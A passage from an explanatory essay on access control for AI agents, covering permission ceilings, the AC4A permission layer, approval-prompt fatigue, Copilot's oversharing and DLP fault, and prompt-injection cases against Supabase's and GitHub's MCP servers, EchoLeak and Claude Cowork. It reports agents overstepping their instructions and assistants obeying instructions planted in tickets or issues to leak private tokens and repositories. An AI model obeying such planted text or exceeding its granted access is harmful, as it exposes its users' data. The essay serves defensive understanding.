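When a task starts, an "access engine" works out the most that it may ever do. The engine takes a template that somebody has approved for this type of task and keeps only what the person behind the task, the agent service and the owners of the data all allow:

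ceiling = template ∩ person's permissions ∩ service's permissions ∩ owners' rules

Crane could presumably delete any volume in his account. But if the template for a staging repair allowed the agent only to read staging logs and restart staging services, the intersection of his permissions and the template's would include no deletions. Someone would have to authorise a new task before the agent could delete a volume.

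An "identity broker" then issues the token. Unlike an ordinary token, this one works only with a cryptographic key that the surrounding software keeps and the model never receives. If PocketOS changed its domains once a week and each token lasted ten minutes, a valid token would exist for 520 minutes a year, about 0.1% of the time. An agent that found the token in a file would still lack the key.

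Silverlock points out a gap in DPoP, the published standard that ties a token to a key. The proof sent with each request covers the request's method and web address but not its body. This would matter a great deal for Railway, whose API uses GraphQL. Every request goes to one address and the body names the operation, so a proof for changing a domain would look the same as a proof for deleting a volume. Silverlock therefore requires the software to finalize the complete request, check it, and then send it unchanged.

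Software can also reduce an agent's permissions while a task is running. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent collects a report from a payment processor and compares it with two ledgers. When the report arrives, the software closes the agent's connections to the processor and to vendor support before passing the report to the model. One ledger entry contains an instruction to send the account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but the software blocks it. The agent can still post a fixed-format summary with no free text to the finance team.

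This approach takes work, because somebody must write a template for every type of task, and Silverlock admits that people grant too much access to avoid support requests. Each time permissions are tightened, every enforcement point has to confirm the change before the data go through, and a single timeout blocks them. Coarse rules will refuse harmless work as well as harmful work. The approach also doesn't solve the case of an assistant that serves a whole team, where Alice may see the revenue figures but Bob may not, and Bob asks about a discussion that draws on them.

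### Permissions finer than the API offers

PocketOS could not have limited its token to domain changes, because the API did not offer tokens that narrow. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a way to add finer permissions in a layer between the agent and the API. The layer intercepts each call and lets it through only if the user's permissions cover it.

Each application arranges its data in a tree. A calendar might have years that contain months and months that contain days. A permission pairs a place in the tree, such as `Year(2026)::Month(June)`, with an action, such as "read", and covers everything below that place. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` means January in every year.

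Suppose an agent requests all events from 1 January to 15 February 2026, but the user has granted read access only to January. AC4A handles the request as follows.

1. It passes the name of the call and its arguments to a "permission function", which the application supplies. The function returns what the call needs: read access to those 46 days.
2. It takes the permissions that the user has granted for the same action and subtracts each from the need, using a second function called `resource_difference`. Subtracting January leaves 1 to 15 February.
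3. It allows the call only if nothing remains. Here fifteen days remain, so AC4A refuses and shows the user what is missing.

The permission function may round up. If it returns all of January and February, the user has to grant access to 59 days for a call that reads 46.

AC4A can't check either function, so a mistake in one can allow calls that should be blocked, without any warning. Sharma and Grossman write that the subtraction is sound as long as it never returns anything outside the original need. This condition is too weak, because a subtraction that always returned "nothing remains" would satisfy it and allow every call. The subtraction must also never remove a part of the need that no permission covers.

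Their sample permission function for a calendar shows how small such a mistake can be. It chooses the action by looking for certain words in the call's name. Words such as "create" or "update" lead to stricter permissions, and a name with none of the listed words counts as a read. "Delete" isn't on the list, so if the calendar had a call named `delete_event`, an agent with permission to read could erase appointments.

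The paper demonstrates the layer on two tasks. In a tic-tac-toe application, the agent needed the user to grant read access before it could see past games, and write access as well before it could delete one. In the other task, an agent used a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet to plan and book a flight. With read access to June, it could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but not book one until the user granted permission for that particular flight, and it then needed another permission to read the credit card.

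For an agent that used web pages, AC4A applied the same permissions by covering the forbidden parts of each page before the agent saw it. But any part that no rule mentions stays visible, which reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. If the site adds a panel of past bookings, the agent can read it until someone writes a rule for it.

Sharma and Grossman deliberately triggered the forbidden requests to show that AC4A would stop them. The demonstrations establish that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often developers write the functions correctly or users grant the right permissions.

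At PocketOS, Railway's resource tree might have had environments under each project, and domains and volumes under each environment. A permission for `Project(rental)::Environment(production)::Domain(?)` would have covered none of what the agent needed to delete a volume. But AC4A checks only the calls that go through it. An agent with a shell and a raw token can bypass it, so AC4A depends on someone having put the tokens out of the agent's reach.

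Sharma and Grossman consider maintaining these functions and page rules the most significant practical limit of AC4A. It also can't yet express a condition such as "purchases under 200 dollars" without treating cheap purchases as a separate kind of resource. Permissions last until the user removes them, so one granted to move an appointment can later be used to delete another scheduled for the same day. AC4A doesn't choose the permissions itself, but it can have a language model draft them for the user to approve. It also has a mode, called YOLO, in which the model grants permissions without approval, which Sharma and Grossman say is not secure.

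### How often people approve

All these remedies leave some decisions to a person. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier figure was 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

In an experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which a language model classifier judges each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

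In this test, the classifier missed 116 commands. Humans caught only six of those, so requiring both to approve would still have let 110 through.

Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison. The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own data at risk, so they may have read less carefully than an engineer protecting her own company's database. The classifier also does worse on some real cases, and in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

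Robb's choice of "Always" was ordinary, since many users have stopped answering permission prompts. Anthropic found that about half of those who use Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so more often.

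Prompts may also fail to cover reading. In auto mode, Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files runs without consulting the classifier because it changes nothing. That is reasonable for source code, but reading a file of passwords is itself harmful, and the NordLayer assistant did so ten times.

People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work, but only 3% of requests for single actions. Some of those rejections surely concern the plan's quality rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. Silverlock would therefore reserve human approval for task templates and a few high-risk actions. Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as a reply to a text message. Companies seldom delete production volumes, so people might read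 such a message carefully.

Creating a token is also a rare decision with large consequences, and at PocketOS a person made it. If Railway had clearly stated on its screen that the token could delete every volume in the account, Crane's company could have decided whether to allow that before any agent was involved.

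## An assistant that reads with its user's permissions: Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read whatever the employee using it can read, so a company that gives it to staff doesn't have to decide separately what it may read. At PocketOS, by contrast, somebody had to create a token before an agent could misuse it. Copilot is built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software, and it had 15 million paid seats by early 2026, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft finds that teams often can't say whether their agents act under their own identity, a user's, or a mix of both. Copilot acts under the identity of the employee using it, so it also inherits every mistake in that employee's permissions.

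### How Copilot finds a document

An employee wants the email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. Microsoft describes what happens when she asks Copilot for it.

1. Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, the service through which Microsoft's programs reach an organisation's emails, chats and files, and a "semantic index" of that material.
2. It adds what it finds to her request, a step called grounding, and sends the result to a language model.
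3. The model writes a response. Copilot consults Graph and the index once more to process it, then shows her the answer.

The semantic index stores each piece of text as a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for praise can therefore find an email that says "amazed" or "elated". One part of the index covers the employee's own mailbox and documents, and the other covers the whole organisation's files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites and documents. The shared part includes files that most employees aren't allowed to open, so Copilot has to filter the search results for each person.

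The filter has to act before the model reads anything. A model that had read a salary file could paraphrase its contents, and a filter on the finished answer would have to recognise the salaries in the new wording. Microsoft's design applies the check early enough, because grounding, according to Microsoft, "only accesses content that the current user is authorized to access."

### Filtering before or after ranking

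Search software can apply permissions before or after it ranks the documents. Suppose the software searches ten documents and passes the best three to the model, and an employee, Priya, asks whether her firm plans to close its Leeds office. The three closest matches are a board paper on the closure, legal advice on redundancies and a budget for severance pay, none of which she has permission to open. She may open only the documents ranked fourth (the Leeds lease), seventh (a staff newsletter), ninth (the fire plan) and tenth (the canteen menu).

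| | Filter first | Filter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Documents ranked | 4, 7, 9, 10 | all ten |
| Best three | 4, 7, 9 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Documents that reach the model | 4, 7, 9 | none |

Priya doesn't see the board paper in either order, but filtering after the search also removes the lease, which she was entitled to see. *Filtering vector search results*, a guide from the open-source search engine OpenSearch, warns that this method may return far fewer results than the user asked for. The software could fetch more documents to compensate. But if Priya may open one document in a thousand, and those are spread evenly through the ranking, it would have to fetch about 3,000 to end up with three.

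The order also matters for secrecy. If a keyword search counted its matches before removing the forbidden ones, Priya would see "3 results" above an empty page. If she then searched for the closure of the Bristol office and saw "0 results", she would have good reason to think that Leeds was closing. This would break the fourth condition, because she would have learned something from documents she never read. Microsoft's *Custom security trimming for Search in SharePoint* recommends filtering first partly because it prevents leaks through hit counts and "refiners", the panels that group results by properties such as author or date. Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search*, written for developers who build their own search, also describes filtering first as the default, but for the quality of the results.

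Filtering afterwards is also risky because the forbidden documents are already among the program's working results, where a log or a faulty line of code can expose them before the filter runs.

Filtering first has its own weakness. It usually relies on copies of the lists of permitted readers, stored in the index, and these can be out of date. If the owner of the lease removed Priya's access an hour ago and the index doesn't yet reflect the change, the search still returns document 4. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem with stored decisions in 1975. A carefully designed system filters first and then checks the few remaining documents against the current permissions. Checking three documents takes very little time, while checking every document in a large company for every question would be far too slow.

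### Oversharing

Even perfect filtering can't protect a file that has the wrong permissions. Suppose a personnel manager saved a salary spreadsheet years ago on a site that all 4,000 employees can open. Nobody looked at it, because the site holds thousands of files and this one has a meaningless name. The company then buys Copilot, and an analyst asks how her pay compares with the rest of her team's. The semantic index connects "pay" with "remuneration" in the spreadsheet, the filter correctly finds that she has permission to open it, and Copilot tells her what her colleagues earn.

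Administrators call this oversharing. Petri's *Copilot Didn't Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* says Copilot is working exactly as designed in such cases and blames years of neglected permissions. Microsoft likewise stresses that indexing a file doesn't change who may open it. Both are right about permissions, but in practice the analyst's access has changed a great deal. The spreadsheet had been protected only by being hard to find, and the manager may have relied on that without realising it. The first condition failed when she saved the file, but this did no harm until search improved.

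Sharing a file through a link that works for everyone in the organisation is common and less risky than it looks. According to Microsoft, the link doesn't put the file in the shared index, and the file enters an employee's personal index only once she has opened the link. By contrast, Microsoft indexes new files daily on any SharePoint site that two or more people can open through the site's own permissions.

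An administrator who suspects oversharing can use one setting to remove a whole site from both ordinary search and the semantic index, but then people who need the files can't search for them either. Office 365 IT Pros recommends Restricted Content Discovery, which hides chosen sites from Copilot and is available to every organisation with Copilot licences. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was tightening this tool to keep content from those sites out of both Copilot and Microsoft 365 search. Petri advises hiding the obviously risky sites first and then looking for the less obvious ones. This order is sensible because hiding a site takes minutes, while correcting the permissions inside it may take weeks. Until someone corrects them, though, the analyst can still open the spreadsheet if a colleague sends her its address, and another agent that uses her account may be able to open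 it too.

### A rule that failed in two folders

A company can also forbid Copilot to use material that its user may open. For example, an author labels an email "Confidential", and a data loss prevention (DLP) policy requires Copilot to leave the content of items with that label out of its answers. The user can still read the email, so Copilot has fewer permissions than its user.

Such a rule makes sense because people pass on what an assistant writes. A manager might ask Copilot for a project update to send to her team, and the draft might include a sentence from a confidential email about redundancies. If she only skims the draft before sending it, the whole team will learn about the redundancies.

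Office 365 IT Pros tested a policy of this kind with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content because of the label. The reply still confirmed that the email existed. According to Microsoft's early documentation for the policy, similar behaviour was intended, and a labelled item could still appear among an answer's citations.

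By the time of that test, Microsoft had fixed a fault in the policy. Customers had first reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using confidential emails despite the policy. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. According to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft found the cause and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the problem. TechInformed reported that the fix had reached most affected environments by 20 February, so the fault probably lasted at least 30 days for some customers.

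The full extent of the defect is unclear. TechInformed found that public copies of Microsoft's notices didn't disclose when it first appeared, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot had processed. The Stack asked Microsoft whether sensitive information had spread beyond its proper boundaries inside organisations, but Microsoft didn't answer.

Microsoft sent a statement to The Stack and to Windows Report, which published *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*. Microsoft said the fault concerned emails the user had written, in the Drafts and Sent Items folders of Outlook's desktop version, and "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see." That is a fair point about the user's permissions, and it makes the fault much less serious than one that shows people each other's mail. But Microsoft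 also said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". The wording of the policies was intact, but they were meant to stop Copilot from using labelled emails, and they didn't do so in those two folders.

Microsoft's rule was right, but the code that enforced it was wrong, so the second condition failed. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, the server correctly enforced a grant that was wrong. The Copilot failure also happened without an attack, whereas exploiting EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw that researchers disclosed in 2025, would require one.

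Office 365 IT Pros points out that confidential messages end up in Sent Items, so the folder seems easy to test. A mailbox with six folders and two labels needs only 12 test emails. However, the design made the mistake easy to overlook. A DLP policy lists what Copilot must leave out, so if the code misses a folder, Copilot can use everything in it and the answers look normal. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, the policy would instead list what Copilot may use, and employees would have noticed a missed folder because its contents would be missing from Copilot's answers. Few companies would accept this approach, because Copilot could use nothing until someone had cleared it.

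The policy had also never covered everything that bore the label. The preview version applied only to files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's personal file storage. Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot would refuse to summarise a labelled document in the chat window but would summarise it if asked from within the document. Microsoft (2025) then extended the policy to emails, but only those sent on or after 1 January 2025. *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) scheduled an update for mid-April that would cover files on employees' own computers.

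A customer can't read Microsoft's code. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance specialist, told The Stack that a customer's security is therefore "only as strong as the provider's latest code push." Customers can look for faults by repeating the Project Bunny test. If an administrator puts a labelled email with an invented name in every folder and asks Copilot about each email every week, a fault like this should show up within days.

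### Customers on a shared server

The second condition failed more seriously at Asana, which makes software for planning and tracking work. On 1 May 2025, Asana launched an MCP server that let customers ask questions about their projects from AI applications. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to MCP users in another, and it took the server offline from 5 to 17 June. According to UpGuard (2025), no external attack was involved.

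Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. The data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* adds that the exposure was limited to each user's own access, so a connection didn't expose a customer's entire account. TechRadar also concludes that the platform was leaking for a month, which assumes the bug was present from launch. Asana wrote only that the bug "could have potentially exposed" information, which leaves open whether anyone saw another company's files.

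Lyons, who covered the incident for The Register, noted that Asana's report gives no details of the coding error, so outsiders can't tell which check was missing or wrong. Still, a server that holds many customers' data must identify which customer sent each request and return only that customer's data.

Asana's customers share a service, unlike the brokerage and the hospital in the second section, and only software separates their data. A new interface to that service has to repeat every check the old one makes, unless the database itself checks the customer's identity.

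Asana reset every connection to the MCP server as part of the repair, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), and users had to reconnect manually. The reset cut off existing access but couldn't remove anything that an assistant at another company might already have copied into a conversation.

### Private repositories in Bing's cache

Copies caused a larger exposure at GitHub, a site where developers store code in "repositories" that they can make public or private. In August 2024 Lasso, an Israeli company that sells security for AI systems, investigated a claim on LinkedIn that OpenAI was training on private repositories and exposing their contents. Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) reports that the repository in question had once been public. GitHub now returned a 404 error ("not found") for it, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, still had its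 pages indexed. Lasso also found that the general Microsoft Copilot, which searches the web rather than an employer's files, could return content from one of Lasso's own private repositories. Lasso's co-founder Ophir Dror explained in TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) that Bing had indexed the repository and kept a copy.

In the simplest case of such a leak, an owner makes a repository public on Monday, perhaps by mistake, and Bing copies its pages. On Tuesday the owner makes it private, and GitHub starts refusing requests from outsiders. On Wednesday somebody asks Copilot about the code, and Copilot reads Bing's copy, which GitHub's permissions don't cover. GitHub has checked every request correctly, but the third condition has failed because Bing got the data legitimately on Monday and passed it on after the repository became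 private.

Lasso (2025) reported that thousands of repositories were exposed in this way, and named IBM, Google, Tencent, PayPal and Microsoft among the companies affected. Some of the repositories contained access keys and tokens. CTech's *Microsoft Copilot flaw exposes thousands of private GitHub repositories* puts the number of affected organisations at more than 16,000. The finding comes from Lasso, which has a commercial interest in it.

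Microsoft considered the caching behaviour "acceptable", according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*. This view has some merit, since the pages were public when Bing copied them and anyone else could have copied them then. But a search engine could request the original page again before giving its copy to an assistant, and withhold the copy if the original was no longer available. That wouldn't affect copies held elsewhere, but it would block the easiest way to get the removed content, which takes no skill beyond asking a question.

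### What withdrawing a permission can undo

A server checks permissions when a request arrives, so withdrawing a permission affects only later requests. For example, an employee named Ben asks Copilot on Monday to summarise an acquisition plan. On Tuesday the plan's owner removes his access, and Copilot can no longer retrieve the plan for him. Monday's summary is still in his chat history, because Microsoft stores each prompt and response with its citations. Ben can delete his history, and administrators can search it or set rules for how long to keep it, but none of this happens automatically when the original file's permissions change.

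According to Microsoft, if a label encrypts a file, the file's protection settings stay with it when someone opens it in an Office application. A copy can therefore keep its restrictions after it leaves the company's servers. Ben's summary, however, is new text that he can retype anywhere.

How much of the damage the owner can repair after a leak depends on the data. A leaked access key stops working once it is replaced, so the owner of an exposed repository should replace every key in it, even if the repository was public for only a few minutes. Source code and medical diagnoses can't be replaced in this way.

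Stopping later requests also takes preparation. Microsoft advises developers to build a fast shutdown mechanism that invalidates an agent's tokens, and to practise using it. If five agents share a token, cancelling it to stop one also stops the other four, so a team may hesitate to cancel it during an incident. Temporary access without an expiry date tends to become permanent because nobody remembers to remove it.

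The owner of the acquisition plan will also want to know who used it before Tuesday. Microsoft recommends logs that record which agent opened which resource, when, and on whose behalf. Copilot's stored citations may also help, since an administrator can look through them to find and delete saved answers that cite the plan. But if Ben has already pasted his summary into an email to a supplier, the email may not show where the text came from.

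## An authorised assistant misdirected by what it reads: Supabase and GitHub

Ben passed on the acquisition plan himself, but an assistant can also pass on data without its user's knowledge if an outsider's text misdirects it, which is called prompt injection. Engineers described a similar failure long before language models existed.

### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler also collected statistics about how customers used the programming language and kept them in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to files there. The same directory held Tymshare's billing records.

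Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file. But when the compiler passed the name to the operating system, the system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

A stricter check on the compiler's identity would have made no difference, because the operating system had identified the program correctly and the program did have the licence. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters". It wrote statistics for Tymshare and debugging output for the customer, and it should have used only the customer's rights for the debugging output. But it had no way to specify which of them a request was for, so the operating system couldn't distinguish between the two.

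Hardy goes through the obvious repairs. The compiler can't reject every file name in another directory, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Rejecting only the name of the billing file isn't enough either, because the directory holds other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

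His own solution is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives its holder the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, much as the command shell passes open files to `cat` in Miller and Shapiro's example. A customer with no right to use the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

Capabilities help Hardy's compiler because its code has a separate place for the customer's file name. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as a single sequence of text. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models therefore can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg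 and Rezk, relates Hardy's problem to information-flow integrity, which concerns how far untrusted input may influence what a trusted program does. With a language model, any text it reads may influence any request it makes.

### A customer's message to a database assistant

Supabase provides software developers with databases and an MCP server that connects AI assistants to those databases. In mid-2025, security researchers at General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a test database that held customers' support tickets and a private table of access tokens for other services. Willison (2025) describes the attack and quotes their report in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

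It also used row-level security, a set of rules that control who may see each row of a table. A rule can limit customers to their own tickets, for example. Pomerium, a security vendor, describes three roles in the demonstration. A customer could create their own tickets and messages through a public form. A human support agent could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. The developer's AI assistant, running in Cursor, connected with a key called `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security by design and allows any command on any table.

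The developer asked the assistant to list the latest tickets. One ticket contained an instruction for the assistant to copy the private tokens into that ticket, and the assistant followed it.

| Step | Permission used | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The customer writes the message | the customer's right to add to their own ticket | allowed |
| The assistant reads the tickets | `service_role` | allowed |
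| The assistant reads the private tokens | `service_role` | allowed |
| The assistant writes the tokens into the ticket | `service_role` | allowed |
| The customer reads the ticket | the customer's right to see their own ticket | allowed |

Every check passed, as at Tymshare. The checks confirmed that the assistant was making the requests and that its key covered each one, but they did not detect that the third and fourth steps served the customer instead of the developer. The second condition therefore held, but the third failed because a party with access passed the data on.

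The first condition had arguably failed as well, since listing tickets doesn't require a key to every table. A narrower role reduces what an attacker can get but doesn't stop the attack. If the assistant had connected with the support agent's role, it couldn't have read the tokens. But it could still have copied other customers' tickets into the attacker's ticket, because support agents need to read them.

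Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes the claim that its MCP server bypasses row-level security, which it says remains fully enforced. It concedes that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. Both accounts fit the same facts, because the database enforced row-level security but exempts `service_role`, the role the server used. Supabase also says that no customer has reported a leak through MCP.

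An outsider could also misdirect the hospital's billing assistant, which emailed out a diagnosis by chance in the second section. If the assistant reads incoming email, anyone who can email it, including a trading agent with no hospital token, can try to get a record out of it. To find this route in an access matrix, an auditor has to list who can write the text an assistant reads, as well as who can read what it writes.

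### One token for public and private code

In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant had a special key. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) showed that an ordinary user's access is enough for an attack. Invariant Labs created a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected it to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server. On GitHub, anyone can file an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed one that was secretly meant to misdirect the assistant. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked the assistant to look at the open issues.

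The assistant read the issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the owner's salary, their plan to move to South America and the names of their private projects.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the private repositories were within reach because the server works with the user's own account. GitHub had no reason to refuse any of the requests. The owner may read private repositories and may write to public ones, and GitHub can't tell that a sentence in the pull request came from a private file. Both Invariant Labs and heise online say that the attack relies on no bug in the server.

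Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive owner could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" instead, as Robb did with Muse.

### EchoLeak

In both demonstrations, a user had to ask the assistant to look at the place where the attacker had written. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, required less of the user. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how one crafted email could get data out of Copilot without the recipient clicking on anything. The email had to get past several defences, including a classifier Microsoft had built to catch injected instructions.

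Copilot's permission filter couldn't prevent this, because the employee is allowed to read her own mail, including mail from strangers, and the filter doesn't check who wrote a document. Once the stranger's email and the company's files were both in the model's context, the remaining barrier was between Copilot and the outside world, and the researchers got through that too.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished patching it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft says no attacker used the flaw to reach sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

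### Willison's rule and the trading agent

Days after EchoLeak was published, Willison stated the pattern as a rule: an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Any two may be acceptable, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to give instructions, or no way to get the data out.

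A single tool can give an agent access to private data, expose it to text from strangers and let it send data out. GitHub's and Supabase's servers each did all three. An email account does too, because it contains private messages, accepts text from strangers and can send replies.

Suppose the trading agent can see the customer's brokerage accounts, read and send her email, and open web pages. Its inbox search has already brought up her diabetes diagnosis. A stranger's email could get the agent to send out both her balances and her diagnosis. She can prevent this by removing the agent's access to private data, its exposure to content from strangers, or its ability to send data out, though each option limits what the agent can do for her in a different way.

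| What she removes | What the agent can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data (accounts, inbox) | trade, check her portfolio, plan for bills | research companies and send out the results |
| Outsiders' text (inbox, web pages) | plan for bills, follow the news | trade on prices and holdings, send reports to her accountant |
| Ways out (sending email, opening addresses it chooses) | write to her accountant, look up new web pages | trade, read her inbox, draft messages for her to send |

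The last option is usually the least disruptive, and Willison also considers the route for sending data out the easiest of the three to remove. Removing it requires care, because opening a web page sends the page's address to an outside server, and an agent that writes its own addresses can put data in them. If the customer wants the agent to follow the news, the agent should get it from a fixed feed.

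Removing the agent's ability to send data out stops it from passing on the diagnosis it has already read. The rule doesn't prevent harms other than data theft. A trading agent that can't send anything out may still follow an instruction in an email to buy worthless shares.

### Read-only access, single projects and closed exits

Supabase's main technical fix was a read-only mode. In this mode, according to Supabase, the server runs database commands as a user who can't write to the database, and it turns off the other tools that change anything. This would have blocked the fourth step of the demonstration, where the assistant added the tokens to the ticket. It also means developers can't use the assistant to change tables or fix records.

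Read-only mode stops the assistant from leaking data by writing it to the database, but the assistant can still read everything its key covers. If the developer has also connected an email or web tool, the data can leak through that tool. Supabase says that prompt injection "remains the number one concern" even in read-only mode.

Supabase also lets developers confine the server to one project. This protects a company's other projects, but it would not have helped in the demonstration, where the tickets and the tokens were in the same database. A third setting turns groups of tools on and off, but an assistant that has to list tickets needs the database tools, and the tokens leaked through those tools.

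Supabase had tried to make the model less likely to follow instructions in the data it read. It wrapped query results in warnings against following them, tested the warnings on weaker models and experimented with classifiers. It reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its firmest advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data. This keeps private data away from the agent, but a developer who wants help with a real customer's ticket then has to copy the details across by hand. For those who run the whole system themselves, Supabase suggests CaMeL, a design that tracks where data came from after the agent has read it.

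For GitHub, Invariant Labs proposes a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session, enforced by software the company sells. The rule compares the repository named in each call with the one in earlier calls and blocks the call if they differ. This suits the demonstrated attack because everything in a public repository is already public, and most strangers can't file issues on a private one. However, the agent can no longer carry out tasks that span repositories, such as updating a shared library and the programs that use it. Invariant Labs' example also covers only repository tools, so data could still leave through another service in the same session.

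Other fixes limit where data can be sent. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode, which restricts the outside servers ChatGPT can contact. Willison welcomes it in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* because the limit doesn't depend on a model's judgement. He adds that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection. OpenAI's security chief said the mode is meant for people at elevated risk, because it removes some functions.

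Two of Anthropic's products show how such a restriction can work as specified and still let data out. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only servers on an approved list. Researchers at Prompt Armor found in January 2026 that an attacker could have an account on one of those servers and receive files sent there. The ordinary Claude chat could open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, except that it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul used that exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic has since removed the exception.

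### How often models still follow injected instructions

These restrictions would be unnecessary if models never followed injected instructions, and models have become much better at resisting them in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says the model's largest gain in agentic safety is in resistance to prompt injection. Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results on a benchmark of indirect attacks, in which the instruction arrives in material the agent reads. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks, and Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and British and American government institutes.

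OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the figures for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the figures for its successor, released in September.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% |
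| Claude Opus 5 | the same, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | the same, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | the same, within 15 attempts | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | the same, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's GPT-Red test, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's GPT-Red test, average | 0.21% |

The two tests use different attacks and count attempts differently, so nobody can rank Opus 5 against Astra from this table. Each developer also has an advantage on its own test. OpenAI trained Astra to resist the same kind of automated attacker that later tested it, and a different attacker might succeed more often.

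How safe a model looks in testing depends heavily on the attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. The human tests alone would have made the model look much safer than it was.

An attack's chance of success also depends on the kind of task and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that in a constrained coding environment, all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

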